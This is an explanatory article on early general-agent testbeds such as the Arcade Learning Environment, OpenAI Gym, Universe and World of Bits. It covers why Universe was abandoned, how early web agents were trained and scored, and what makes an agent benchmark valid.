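# What early general-agent testbeds teach about evaluating autonomous AI agents

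## What were the early general-agent testbeds?

General-agent testbeds are collections of games, simulated worlds and web pages that AI researchers use to train agents and measure how many different things they can do. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing an environment and acting in it. The environment is the game, website or computer the agent acts in, including the rules that determine how the environment responds. A testbed gives many environments a common interface, so researchers can move an agent from one to another with little rewriting.

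The best-known early general-agent testbeds were the Arcade Learning Environment, OpenAI Gym, Project Malmo, DeepMind Lab, OpenAI Universe and World of Bits, which appeared between 2012 and 2017. Their builders hoped that work on them would lead to agents with broad abilities, at a time when the most successful AI systems each did one thing.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

These testbeds were mainly used for reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual cycle. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An episode is one run of this cycle, from reset until the environment reaches an end state. The agent's aim is to maximize its average total reward per episode.

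In Pong, the early table-tennis video game, for example, the observation is the picture on the screen and the action is to move the paddle up or down. The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when the agent misses it, and 0 otherwise. An episode is a game to 21 points, so the total reward lies between −21 and +21.

The agent chooses its moves by a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on the observation, perhaps 30% for up and 70% for down when the ball is low on the screen. The agent isn't told what a ball is, and its policy is arbitrary at first, so the paddle jitters about. The learning algorithm plays many games and adjusts the policy to make actions more likely if they tended to come before won points and less likely if they tended to come before lost points.

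This is hard because the reward comes late. The stroke that wins a point happens many frames before the point itself, and nothing the agent does in between matters. Algorithms commonly deal with the delay by crediting an action at time *t* with all the rewards that follow it, counting later rewards for less. The credit is R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In Pong, even random play returns the ball now and then, so there is always something to learn from. Other games have sparse rewards, which are so rare that random play almost never earns one, so the method usually has nothing to learn from.

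### Why researchers wanted many environments

A program may play Pong superbly because its designers tried different ways of processing the picture and kept whatever scored best on Pong, but the resulting method may fail on the next game. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, gave this as a reason for building a testbed from a whole console's catalogue of games. They argued that testing on a handful of problems invites designers to fit their method to those problems, and ignores the expert labour needed to move to each new domain. They wanted environments that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might meet in practice, and made by someone other than the experimenter. Commercial games met the last condition because their developers had no stake in anyone's learning algorithm.

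"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" (2013) describes an experiment in which several methods were tuned on five Atari games and then tested on fifty others. One method, which detected objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the rest. This supported the worry that a method tuned on a few games might not work as well on others.

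There was also a theoretical reason to use many environments. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) started from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of general intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If that definition is right, no single environment, however difficult, can measure general intelligence.

The word "general" covered two different goals, however. Bellemare and colleagues wanted a general learning method. They trained each method from scratch on each game, with 5,000 practice episodes before 500 scored ones, producing a separate player for every game. By the end of 2016, OpenAI wanted a general player that would apply what it had learned in old games to a new one. A method that learns sixty games separately may still not produce a player that learns a sixty-first any faster.

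### From Atari games to web pages

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), from a group largely at the University of Alberta, went online in 2012 and appeared in a journal in 2013. It runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, on an emulator. The agent sees the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and can make any of 18 joystick inputs. The reward is usually the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. Because the original hardware was so old, a modern computer could run the games at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times their normal speed, so agents could get a lot of practice in little time.

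Bellemare and colleagues reported results on 55 games. The learning agents beat simple baselines such as random play in 40 of them, but no method did well in every game. The breakthrough came in 2015 with the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates from the screen how much future reward each joystick input will bring. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues describe DQN as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games, and count hundreds of papers that had used ALE by then.

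OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory founded in December 2015, released OpenAI Gym in April 2016. Gym used the same few commands for ALE's games, simulated robots, the board game Go, textbook control problems and exercises such as adding long numbers. One command reset the environment, and another took an action and returned the observation, the reward and a flag for the end of the episode. The observations and actions varied by environment, from a screen and a joystick to a robot's joints. In its launch post, OpenAI said that existing collections of environments had too little variety and that small differences in rewards or permitted actions made published results hard to compare.

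Three-dimensional worlds came next. Microsoft released Project Malmo as open-source software in July 2016; until then, only a small group of computer scientists had used it (Linn, 2016, *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research*). Malmo places the agent in Minecraft, a game whose players walk around a world of blocks, dig and build. Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016, *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*) chose the game because they wanted to support flexible agents that learn diverse tasks in complex surroundings. Experimenters could set many kinds of tasks inside the same world, rather than work through a fixed list of games.

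DeepMind Lab followed in December, built on the engine of the 1999 shooting game Quake III Arena. The agent receives a first-person view as pixels and can walk, jump, crouch, look around and, in some levels, tag opponents with a laser. Beattie and colleagues described 13 example levels. In the fruit-gathering levels, an apple gives a small reward, a melon a large one and a lemon a small penalty. Other levels are mazes, one of which is regenerated for every episode, so the agent has to explore rather than rely on a map it learned earlier. The game pauses until the agent chooses its next action.

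DeepMind announced Lab on 5 December 2016, the same day OpenAI released Universe, which was much larger. OpenAI's announcement, *Universe* (2016), reports a thousand environments, most of them small Flash games that ran in a web browser, with "hundreds" ready for RL. Only 100 of the Flash games came with a reward. The agent saw the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements, so in principle it could use any program that a person can. The games kept running while the agent chose its next action.

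Universe also contained 80 small browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a mock e-mail program. They were part of *World of Bits*, a testbed for agents that use a keyboard and mouse to carry out tasks on web pages. The testbed also included offline approximations of real websites. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in August 2017.

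### What the builders promised

OpenAI (2016) had published its plan in June, written by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It planned to build a "living metric" from Gym environments, measuring how well an agent achieves its user's goal across a wide range of them, and to train one agent that could solve any game in the set. With Universe, OpenAI wanted to go further and develop a single agent that could use its past experience there to quickly master unfamiliar and difficult environments, which it called a major step towards general intelligence.

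In MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, said Universe's most important product would be "general-purpose algorithms" that apply what they learned from long practice in many areas to new problems. People could then, he said, use them for robotics, language and whatever else they liked. Brockman told the magazine that Universe would succeed if its collection was so rich and diverse that any agent that did well across it must have learned something general.

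The argument depends mostly on that "must", which is open to question. With enough practice, an agent might learn a separate trick for each of a thousand games. Variety makes this harder, but only testing the agent on unfamiliar games can rule it out.

OpenAI modelled Universe on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The error rate of image-recognition programs on ImageNet fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, and OpenAI hoped Universe would become easier for agents in a similar way. Jack Clark, who worked on Universe at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI that "AI's new strategic battleground is about environments and computation, rather than static datasets". A laboratory that trains agents needs many rich environments, and Clark saw the releases from DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Facebook's tools for the strategy game StarCraft, as signs that competitors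 had reached the same view.

Emma Brunskill, an RL specialist then at Carnegie Mellon University, found Universe exciting but told MIT Technology Review that she doubted it would lead to a full-blown general AI. An RL agent learns by making a great many mistakes, which are harmless in a game but can harm people in a classroom or a hospital. She did not want "a million students not learn fractions" while an agent worked out how to teach. Her objection applies even if agents could become good at Universe, because a skill that takes millions of failures to acquire is of little use where failures do harm, unless the agent can transfer most of it from a safe setting.

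### Training, measuring and validity

OpenAI introduced Universe as a platform for "measuring and training" general intelligence, but the two uses favor different kinds of environment. A good training environment takes little compute to run, gives rewards often and lets the agent meet the same situations thousands of times. That repetition is a problem for measurement, because a high score may reflect practice on the test itself.

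Brockman and colleagues saw the difficulty when they designed Gym. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, contest organisers can hide the answers to the test questions. In RL, they would have to run every contestant's code on unseen environments, which Brockman and colleagues thought would take too much computation. They instead asked users to publish their code and describe their method, so that others could judge whether it had overfitted, or adapted so closely to the tested tasks that it would do badly on others. Gym's tasks were also meant for agents that start from scratch, with transfer from one task to another left for later. Universe also launched without a benchmark for transfer, the ability it was meant to develop, though OpenAI promised one "in upcoming weeks". Users therefore had many environments for training but no agreed way to measure transfer.

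Later work on evaluation supplies a more exact vocabulary for what a measurement needs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split the problem into two conditions:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A grader is the program, model or person that makes this decision.

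A reported success shows that an agent has the ability, and a reported failure shows that it doesn't, only when both conditions hold. A shortcut lets an agent without the ability complete the task, and a broken website stops an agent that has it. An unreliable grader can pass bad work or reject good work.

Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. They also cite SWE-bench Verified as a benchmark with a weak grader. Agents repair faults in real software, and the benchmark then runs tests on the result. The tests miss some cases, so a wrong repair can pass.

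The Atari experiments of 2012 had already produced something close to the τ-bench result. In Tennis, an agent needs fairly elaborate behaviour to win a point but can avoid losing points with very simple behaviour. Bellemare and colleagues found that a policy of doing nothing scored best in Tennis and a few other games. Ranking by score therefore placed an agent with no ability above agents that had trained for thousands of episodes.

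Game testbeds were especially vulnerable to faults of this kind because the same score usually served as both the training reward and the reported result. If the score favoured the wrong behaviour, agents would learn that behaviour in training, and it would then count as progress in the evaluation.

### In what sense the testbeds stalled

Research moved on before the promised general agent appeared, but some of the testbeds had a lasting influence. Atari games remained a standard test for RL algorithms, and Gym's reset and step commands became a common way to write environments. OpenAI deprecated Universe after about a year and a half and pointed users to a successor, *Gym Retro*, which returned to classic video games and included about a thousand of them. OpenAI archived Gym Retro as well in May 2026.

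In an October 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Andrej Karpathy, who worked on World of Bits at OpenAI, called the years of RL on games "a misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. He said he had always been suspicious of games as a route to general intelligence and had wanted an agent more like an accountant. He was speaking in hindsight, and his own project, the web-based alternative to games, did not produce a general agent at the time either. OpenAI later built ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer for its user, and team member Casey Chu traced that work back to about 2017. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the team's codename for the computer-use part was "World of Bits 2".

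## Why was OpenAI Universe abandoned?

OpenAI deprecated Universe in April 2018, sixteen months after launching it. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), the post that announced a replacement, attributes Universe's poor results to its environments in a single sentence. They ran asynchronously (they did not wait for the agent), could run only in real time, and were often unreliable because Universe had to work out the state of a game from the screen image. OpenAI appears never to have published a longer post-mortem, so any fuller account is partly inference.

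All three properties come from letting agents operate unmodified programs through a screen, keyboard and mouse, the same decision that made Universe so broad.

### One step in a Universe environment

A Universe environment had two parts. The remote was a program, such as a racing game, running inside a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The client was code that ran alongside the agent. The two parts could be on the same machine or on different continents, and they communicated through VNC, a system for viewing and controlling one computer's desktop from another.

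The example in OpenAI's documentation is a browser game called Dusk Drive, in which one step goes roughly like this:

1. The agent receives the latest picture of the remote desktop, 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high, and chooses an action, such as pressing the up arrow.
2. The client sends the action to the container as a VNC keyboard event. The browser treats the key as held down until the agent releases it.
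3. The game keeps running, and the VNC server sends changes in the picture back to the client.
4. A separate program in the container works out the reward and sends it to the client over a second connection, which also carries diagnostics and commands such as which game to load.
5. The client gives the agent the newest picture, any reward that has arrived, a flag for the end of the episode, and measurements of the current lag.

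To the agent's programmer, this looked much like any other Gym environment, but it needed a lot of software underneath. OpenAI wanted one process to run 20 environments at 60 frames per second, which would have meant transferring 3 gigabytes per second if every frame were read in full. Its engineers therefore wrote their own VNC client and tried many combinations of servers, encodings and undocumented settings. At launch, Clark remarked on how much time the team had spent building the platform.

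Because Universe agents controlled programs through VNC, nobody had to modify a spreadsheet or photo editor before an agent could use it. People could use the same interface, so researchers could compare agents with human players and record human demonstrations by saving the VNC traffic.

### How Universe found rewards

Most software doesn't produce a reward for an RL agent. For Atari games, researchers could read the score from the console's memory. Flash games stored their scores in too many different ways for this to work, so OpenAI read the scores off the screen.

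Standard text-recognition software worked well on plain fonts and clean backgrounds but struggled with the unusual fonts, moving backgrounds and animations of many games, and with objects that covered the digits. So OpenAI built its own neural network to read the scores and ran it inside the container.

Misreading the score could corrupt training. Suppose a player's score rises from 100 to 110, but the network reads the new score as 710. The agent then gets a reward of 610 instead of 10, and the learning algorithm strongly reinforces whatever the agent had just done. The same mistake would inflate the agent's reported result, which Zhu and colleagues would call a failure of outcome validity.

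The method also needed games with an on-screen score that the network could read. By launch, OpenAI had looked through more than 30,000 Flash games but had rewards for only 100. Across the whole platform, OpenAI counted "a few hundred" environments with rewards out of more than 1,000. People could still record demonstrations in the others, but an RL agent had nothing to maximize in them.

Extending Universe to useful software would have made this harder. A spreadsheet has no score, so someone would have to define success for each task and write a program to check it.

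### No time to think

Universe's games kept running while the agent chose an action, whereas games in the Arcade Learning Environment and DeepMind Lab wait for the agent. OpenAI warned users that an agent could not take "thinking breaks" and had to keep sending actions at all times.

The delay came mostly from the network. In a test with the online game slither.io, OpenAI measured an average reaction time of 150 milliseconds over the public internet. The picture took 110 milliseconds to arrive, the agent took 10 to choose an action, and the action took 30 to have an effect. The total fell to 80 milliseconds over a local network and 40 within a single machine. People take about 250 milliseconds to react, so the agent was faster than a human even over the public internet.

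Lag makes learning harder. In Pong, the ball has moved on by the time the agent's key press arrives, so the agent must learn to act according to where the ball will be. If the lag varies, the same action in response to the same picture sometimes hits the ball and sometimes misses. The learning algorithm then has to separate the effect of the action from the effect of the lag.

Universe's version of Pong was especially demanding because it ran at four times normal speed. A lag of 150 milliseconds was equivalent to 0.6 seconds of ordinary play. Human players scored −11, while OpenAI's agent reached +17 after an hour of training. An agent could therefore learn in real time, at least in a simple game with a short lag.

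OpenAI (2016) also released code for a starter agent, with approximate training times for Pong. The agent used A3C, an RL algorithm in which several copies of the agent, called workers, play in parallel and pool what they learn.

| How the agent played Pong | Workers and hardware | Time to solve the game |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in the emulator | 32 workers on a very large cloud machine | 10 minutes |
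| Directly in the emulator | 16 workers on a large cloud machine | Within 30 minutes |
| Directly in the emulator | High-end MacBook Pro | Just under 2 hours |
| Over VNC, with agent and game on nearby cloud machines | Not stated | Under 2 hours |
| Over VNC, with the game in the cloud and the agent elsewhere | Not stated | The agent had difficulty solving it |

It's unclear how much VNC slowed learning. The VNC runs that took 2 hours may have used different hardware or a different number of workers than those that took 30 minutes, and the laptop took nearly 2 hours without any VNC. The last two rows are better evidence that lag matters. The agent learned the game when the machines were nearby and the reaction time could be as low as 40 milliseconds, but it struggled when it ran outside the cloud. OpenAI blamed the lag, although moving the agent would also have changed the computer it ran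 on.

Network lag was a problem for measurement as well as training. If an agent can solve Pong from one building but not from another, its score partly measures the network connection. An agent with the relevant ability may fail because of lag, which violates task validity. Researchers at different laboratories would have needed to match their lag as well as their code to compare results.

Running in real time also limited how much practice an agent could get. Researchers could speed up Atari games, but not Flash games in Universe. In the slither.io experiments, one agent typically controlled 32 copies of the game and acted five times per second in each, for 160 actions per second in total. At that rate, ten million actions take about 17 hours. Giving an agent the same practice in each of 1,000 games, one after another, would take about two years. More machines could shorten this, but every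 extra copy of a game needed its own desktop and usually its own browser.

Testing agents in real time can still be useful, because some tasks, such as driving, don't pause while the agent decides. OpenAI presented lag as part of the "real-world griminess" that other testbeds left out, and language models that take seconds to choose a move now face a similar problem in real-time games. But if a testbed always runs in real time, researchers can't tell whether an agent failed because it chose badly or because it chose too slowly. If the environment can also pause, they can test the quality of an agent's choices separately from its speed.

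### The move to Gym Retro

OpenAI launched the Retro Contest and a preliminary version of Gym Retro on 5 April 2018. A notice on Universe's code repository directed users to the new library, and two days later OpenAI archived the starter agent.

Work on Universe had probably slowed long before OpenAI deprecated it. The last change log entry in OpenAI's documentation is from February 2017, two months after the launch. Even with a deprecation notice at the top, the documentation still listed upcoming releases of the source code for the remotes, tools for adding new environments and a collection of human demonstrations.

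Gym Retro gave up Universe's most distinctive feature, the ability to work with almost any program. It supported only old video games that an emulator could run, and agents pressed the buttons of a game controller instead of using a keyboard and mouse. An agent could master every game in the collection without using a web page, a spreadsheet or any other software that people use at work.

Emulators gave OpenAI control over the environment. An emulator can advance a game by one frame and wait for the agent's decision before advancing it again, so network lag no longer affects play. It can also save a game at any point and restart from there, which lets an agent practise a difficult passage without replaying everything before it. An emulator also gives access to the game's memory, and OpenAI released a tool that helped users find where a game stored values such as the score. Rewards based on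 these values were more accurate than rewards read off the screen, though agents could still collect points without playing the game as intended.

The contest also provided the kind of transfer test OpenAI had promised for Universe. Entrants could train their agents on levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, or on anything else they liked. OpenAI then tested the agents on new levels made for the contest, letting them practice on each for about 18 hours. In OpenAI's own trials, PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, scored nearly twice as high when it was first trained on the old levels. People still did much better after practicing for two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level.

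The Sonic contest was a much narrower test than Universe had needed. It measured whether an agent could transfer its skills to new levels of familiar games, whereas Universe's goal was an agent that could move between racing games, e-mail programs and flight-booking sites.

### How well do the explanations hold up?

Gym Retro provides a rough check on OpenAI's explanation because it fixed all three faults OpenAI had named. If those had been the only obstacles, agents should have made rapid progress towards general ability. They did well in some games, such as the shooter *Gradius*, where points come often and survival depends on fast reactions. But OpenAI reported that existing algorithms did poorly when rewards were sparse or a game required planning more than a few seconds ahead. OpenAI expected the full collection of games to require techniques that did not yet exist.

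The comparison is imperfect because the two platforms contained different games. Still, it suggests that Universe's engineering made research slow and unreliable, and that the algorithms were too weak to produce a general agent even on a better platform. OpenAI's short explanation covers only the engineering problem.

OpenAI tried to train one agent jointly on many environments, but the system was unwieldy and the models did not generalize, according to *John Schulman*, TeamDay's summary of an interview with the OpenAI co-founder who developed PPO. Schulman still considers Universe the right idea, but too early, perhaps by a decade. His account indicates that, before abandoning Universe, OpenAI did try to build the general agent it had promised.

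The shortage of rewards is a weaker explanation for the early failure. It limited how far Universe could grow, and adding rewards took work. But Universe had a few hundred environments with rewards, far more than the 55 Atari games on which Bellemare and colleagues had reported results. If agents had learned general skills from those environments, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to add rewards to the rest.

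Universe's dependence on Flash probably mattered even less, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention it. Adobe announced in July 2017 that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020, which made Flash games a poor basis for a long-term testbed. But OpenAI moved to Gym Retro more than two and a half years before that deadline, and Universe's containers included their own browser, so the games didn't depend on what ordinary users had installed.

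Difficulty alone doesn't explain the decision either. OpenAI had deliberately made the full platform too hard for the methods of the time, hoping that progress would follow as it had on ImageNet. But the programs tested on ImageNet already classified most of the photographs correctly in 2010, so researchers could see whether a new idea helped. If every agent scores close to zero on a task, researchers can't tell from the results which one is better. Universe had easier tasks, such as Pong and some racing games, but agents could learn these one at a time without becoming more general.

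### Karpathy's diagnosis

Karpathy thinks the whole approach, including his own work on web agents, skipped a necessary first step. In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said the project was so early that OpenAI "shouldn't have been working on that". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses a huge amount of computation and learns nothing. He thinks the agent first needed the "power of representation" that a neural network gets from learning to predict large amounts of text. A representation is the network's internal way of describing what it observes, for example as a button labelled "Cancel" rather than as a patch of grey pixels.

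Suppose an agent must click on a text box and type a particular five-letter word. On Universe's screen, a box 60 pixels wide and 20 high covers about one pixel in 655, and there are almost 12 million possible five-letter strings. An agent that clicks once at random and then types five random letters would need nearly 8 billion attempts, on average, to earn its first reward. Each attempt takes six actions, so at 160 actions per second this would take about nine years.

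An agent that can read the instruction and recognise the box might succeed on its first attempt. Rewards are sparse only for an agent that starts with no knowledge, even though the environment and reward rule are the same for both. Missing representations and sparse rewards are therefore closely connected explanations, and adding more reward signals to Universe would have addressed only part of the problem.

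Evidence from the launch supports Karpathy. OpenAI found that RL failed to explore some browser tasks effectively, but that agents could solve them by learning to copy recorded human actions (behavioural cloning). The demonstrations gave the agents a sensible starting point. Pretraining on text provides one for a far wider range of tasks, and the computer-using agents that later succeeded were built on pretrained language models.

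His diagnosis fits the web tasks better than the simple games. In the racing game *Neon Race*, OpenAI's starter agent, without any pretraining, reached 80% of the maximum score within one to two hours with 16 workers, and the full score in about 12 hours. The game rewarded the agent often enough for trial and error to work. But the agent learned nothing there that it could use in an e-mail program, and OpenAI warned that it had tuned the agent for Pong and could not guarantee its performance elsewhere.

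OpenAI had also recognised in 2016 that agents needed broad knowledge. In its launch post, it complained that agents started every task from scratch, and argued that experience of many tasks would let them develop "world knowledge" and reusable strategies. OpenAI therefore expected agents to gain this knowledge by training in Universe, whereas Karpathy now thinks they needed much of it before they could start to learn there.

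### Should agents learn from raw experience?

Richard Sutton, an RL pioneer who won the 2024 Turing Award, disagrees that an agent should begin with human text and argues that large language models are a dead end. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) summarises the case for his view: language models can't learn on the job, and an architecture that could would not need a special training phase.

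Patel asked Karpathy why an AI shouldn't look at a computer screen and work out what is going on from scratch, since animals enter the world without labels or language and have to make sense of it. OpenAI had asked agents in Universe to do something close to this.

Karpathy replied that animals don't really start from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother minutes after birth, an ability he attributed to evolution rather than RL. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a system built-in knowledge and abilities before it learns through RL. He said a single algorithm that could learn everything by itself would be wonderful, but he wasn't sure one existed.

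Patel objected that evolution and pretraining provide different things. The human genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain, so evolution must mainly supply a way of learning, while pretraining supplies a great deal of knowledge. If so, the zebra example doesn't show that an artificial agent must first be pretrained on the internet. It might need a better learning algorithm instead.

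Karpathy accepted part of this. He said that pretraining gives a network both knowledge and more general abilities, such as learning from examples in its current input, and that the knowledge may sometimes hold models back. He wants researchers to find ways to remove some of it while keeping what he calls the "cognitive core", the part that solves problems. He and Sutton still disagree about how to obtain that core. Karpathy thinks imitating human text is the method that currently works, while Sutton wants agents to learn continually from their own experience.

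Universe's failure doesn't settle whether Karpathy or Sutton is right, because its agents had neither a pretrained model nor an algorithm that could learn efficiently from a few hours of experience. It shows that the RL methods of 2016, starting from random key presses, could not learn general computer use with the practice available. A much better learning algorithm might have succeeded, but nobody had one. The later success of pretrained agents supports Karpathy's advice about what to build first, but it doesn't show that Sutton's alternative is impossible.

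## Why did the first web agents fail, and what changed?

Karpathy claimed that web agents first needed pretraining. World of Bits is a better test of this claim than Universe, because researchers kept using the simplest World of Bits tasks for years. They tried narrower exploration, far more human demonstrations and eventually pretrained language models, and each approach worked to some extent. The original agents failed mainly because they almost never completed longer tasks by chance and had too few demonstrations to learn from.

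### Three sets of tasks

Shi and colleagues wanted web tasks that were varied and realistic, but they also needed clear rewards and pages that stayed the same between experiments. They built three sets of tasks that balanced these aims differently.

MiniWoB, short for Mini World of Bits, was a set of 100 small web pages that the researchers wrote by hand. Each page showed an instruction above a simple interface, in an area the size of an Atari screen. The agent might have to tick certain checkboxes, forward an email or book a flight from an invented list. Since the researchers controlled the pages, they could include code that checked the result. Most tasks gave a single reward at the end, +1 for success or −1 for failure, and some gave partial credit.

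FormWoB used the booking forms of four airline websites. The agent received the details of a trip and had to enter them in the form. Its reward depended on the fraction of fields that matched the correct values. If the form asked for two airports and two dates, an agent that got only the departure date wrong would earn three-quarters of the full reward, although the search would be useless to the traveller. Partial credit helps in training because it rewards progress, but it also makes it hard to tell from an average reward how often the agent did the job.

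QAWoB was the largest set, with 11,650 questions that people could answer using real websites. Crowdworkers produced them from 521 templates. A template might ask for a museum's opening hours, with the museum's name left blank. The agent earned a reward only for clicking the page element that contained the answer, not for finding the right website or page.

### Replaying a website from a recording

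FormWoB and QAWoB relied on real websites, which change all the time. To keep the tasks stable, Shi and colleagues recorded the traffic between the browser and the website while people demonstrated each task. When an agent later requested a page, their software returned the recorded response instead of contacting the live site.

This worked only while the agent stayed within the recording. If it followed a link that no demonstrator had used, there was no recorded response to return, so the researchers ended the episode with zero reward. They could have passed the request on to the live website, but then two agents tested a month apart might have seen different pages.

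The rule made experiments repeatable but penalised some sensible behaviour. Suppose the demonstrators found a museum's opening hours through a search box, and an agent instead opens a list of museums by city. The list may lead to the right answer, but the attempt ends at the first unrecorded page. This is a failure of task validity, like network lag in Universe. The rule also kept agents from recovering from a wrong click by going back, the way people do.

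### How well the agents did

Shi and colleagues' agent mainly used screen pixels, along with features that marked where text on the page matched the instruction. The researchers first trained it by behavioural cloning on about ten minutes of human demonstrations per task, or roughly 200 attempts, and then continued with reinforcement learning.

On MiniWoB, random actions achieved 20.8% of the human success rate, behavioural cloning 24.8% and RL after cloning 34.8%. Cloning and RL together therefore added 14 percentage points to the random score. On tasks that required both the mouse and the keyboard, the agents reached only 7.8%.

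The agent also generalised poorly on the airline forms. On United's website, it reached 20 to 30% of the human level on the trips it had trained on, but 16% on new ones, even though only the details of the trip had changed.

Even these modest scores overstated how often the agents succeeded, because Shi and colleagues excluded episodes that ended with zero reward when they calculated success rates. If an agent earned a positive reward in 10 of 100 attempts, a negative reward in another 10 and zero in the remaining 80, its calculated success rate would be 50%, even though it succeeded in only 10% of its attempts.

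They also counted a task as solved if the agent reached half the human success rate, so if people completed a task 90% of the time, an agent needed only 45%. By this standard, random action solved 12 of the tasks. Random clicking can succeed often on simple pages. If a page has two buttons and clicks elsewhere do nothing, it will press the correct button first half the time. The number of tasks an agent solved is therefore hard to interpret without the random agent's number for comparison.

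Shi and colleagues published the random baseline and concluded that the gap between agents and people remained large. Their scores support that conclusion, especially since the scoring was generous.

### Why the agents rarely found a reward

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why longer tasks were so hard. Suppose an agent can choose from 1,200 actions at each step, most of them clicks at different points on a grid, and the correct button covers 10 of those points. A random agent then clicks the button once every 120 steps on average, which gives RL plenty to learn from.

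Now suppose the task requires three such clicks in a row, and any wrong click ends the attempt. The chance of success is (1/120)³, so the agent needs about 1.7 million attempts on average to earn its first reward. Nearly all attempts end at the first click, so they also take about 1.7 million steps. Within a budget of 1 million steps, the agent has a 44% chance of earning at least one reward, and one success in a million steps is very little to learn from. Requiring a fourth click raises the average to more than 200 million attempts.

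Demonstrations can improve these odds. If copying people makes the agent choose each correct click one time in five, it will complete the three-click task once in 125 attempts on average, and RL can then take over. But the agent also has to work on pages that differ from those in the demonstrations, and ten minutes of recordings cover few of the possible variations. An agent that has memorised where people clicked may do little better than chance when the button moves.

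This explains why Shi and colleagues gained so little from behavioural cloning. It also suggests two remedies that don't require a language model, and researchers tried both. One is to give the agent fewer wrong actions to choose from, and the other is to give it many more demonstrations.

### Narrowing the search

Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, used demonstrations to limit what the agent tried, rather than training it to copy them. Their method has four main steps:

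1. A program turns each demonstration into many possible "workflows", which describe the actions loosely. One workflow for forwarding an email is to click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box and click "Send".
2. A simple exploration policy selects a workflow and chooses at random among the actions that fit each step. It learns which workflows tend to earn rewards.
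3. The system stores the successful attempts.
4. A more capable neural network learns from the stored successes, and later from its own attempts.

If each step of a workflow leaves ten possible actions, three correct choices in a row happen once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in 1.7 million in the earlier example. The exploration policy only has to succeed occasionally, so that the neural network has successes to learn from.

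The exploration policy alone completed 3% of the email tasks, but the network that learned from its successes completed 99%. The same network reached 43% when Liu and colleagues trained it with behavioural cloning followed by RL. In a task with 5 to 12 checkboxes to tick, the success rates were 84% with workflows and 0% with cloning and RL. The cloned agents often pressed "Submit" too early, probably because every demonstration contained that click while the choice of boxes varied. They also got stuck ticking and unticking the same box.

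On several of the hardest tasks, ten demonstrations with workflows worked better than 1,000 with cloning and RL. The method also worked on a copy of the Alaska Airlines form, where Liu and colleagues put a random agent's chance of any positive reward below 10<sup>−20</sup>. With one demonstration, their agent averaged a reward of 0.97. The best earlier result, from Shi and colleagues, was 0.57 with about 80 demonstrations.

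Besides improving exploration, Liu and colleagues changed the agent's interface and network. Their agent used the Document Object Model (DOM), the structured text form of a web page that a browser holds. It could select a button directly rather than find the right pixels, and a MiniWoB page typically has only 10 to 50 elements to choose from. It typed only text copied from the instruction. Even with ordinary cloning and RL, their network beat Shi and colleagues' agent on most tasks, so the new interface and network account for some of the improvement.

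These choices also restricted what the agent could do. Liu and colleagues tested it on the 40 of the 80 then-public MiniWoB tasks that needed no other kinds of action. They added harder tasks, with longer sequences, changing layouts and instructions that used synonyms, and called the extended collection MiniWoB++. The agent failed completely at one of the added tasks, which required it to act on every matching post in a social media feed.

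### More demonstrations

In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) returned to Shi and colleagues' original approach of training a mouse-and-keyboard agent with behavioural cloning and RL. They suspected that the approach had needed more data than the 17 hours of demonstrations Shi and colleagues had collected. They paid 77 people to complete MiniWoB++ tasks and collected about 6,300 hours, or 2.4 million demonstrations. They then trained one agent on all 104 tasks, and its average score matched that of the human participants.

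To isolate the effect of data, the researchers varied the number of demonstrations but kept training at 2 billion frames. With about six hours of demonstrations, a thousandth of the full dataset, the agent did no better than one trained by RL alone. Its performance kept improving as they added data, up to the full dataset. They concluded that the size of the dataset had been "the primary missing factor".

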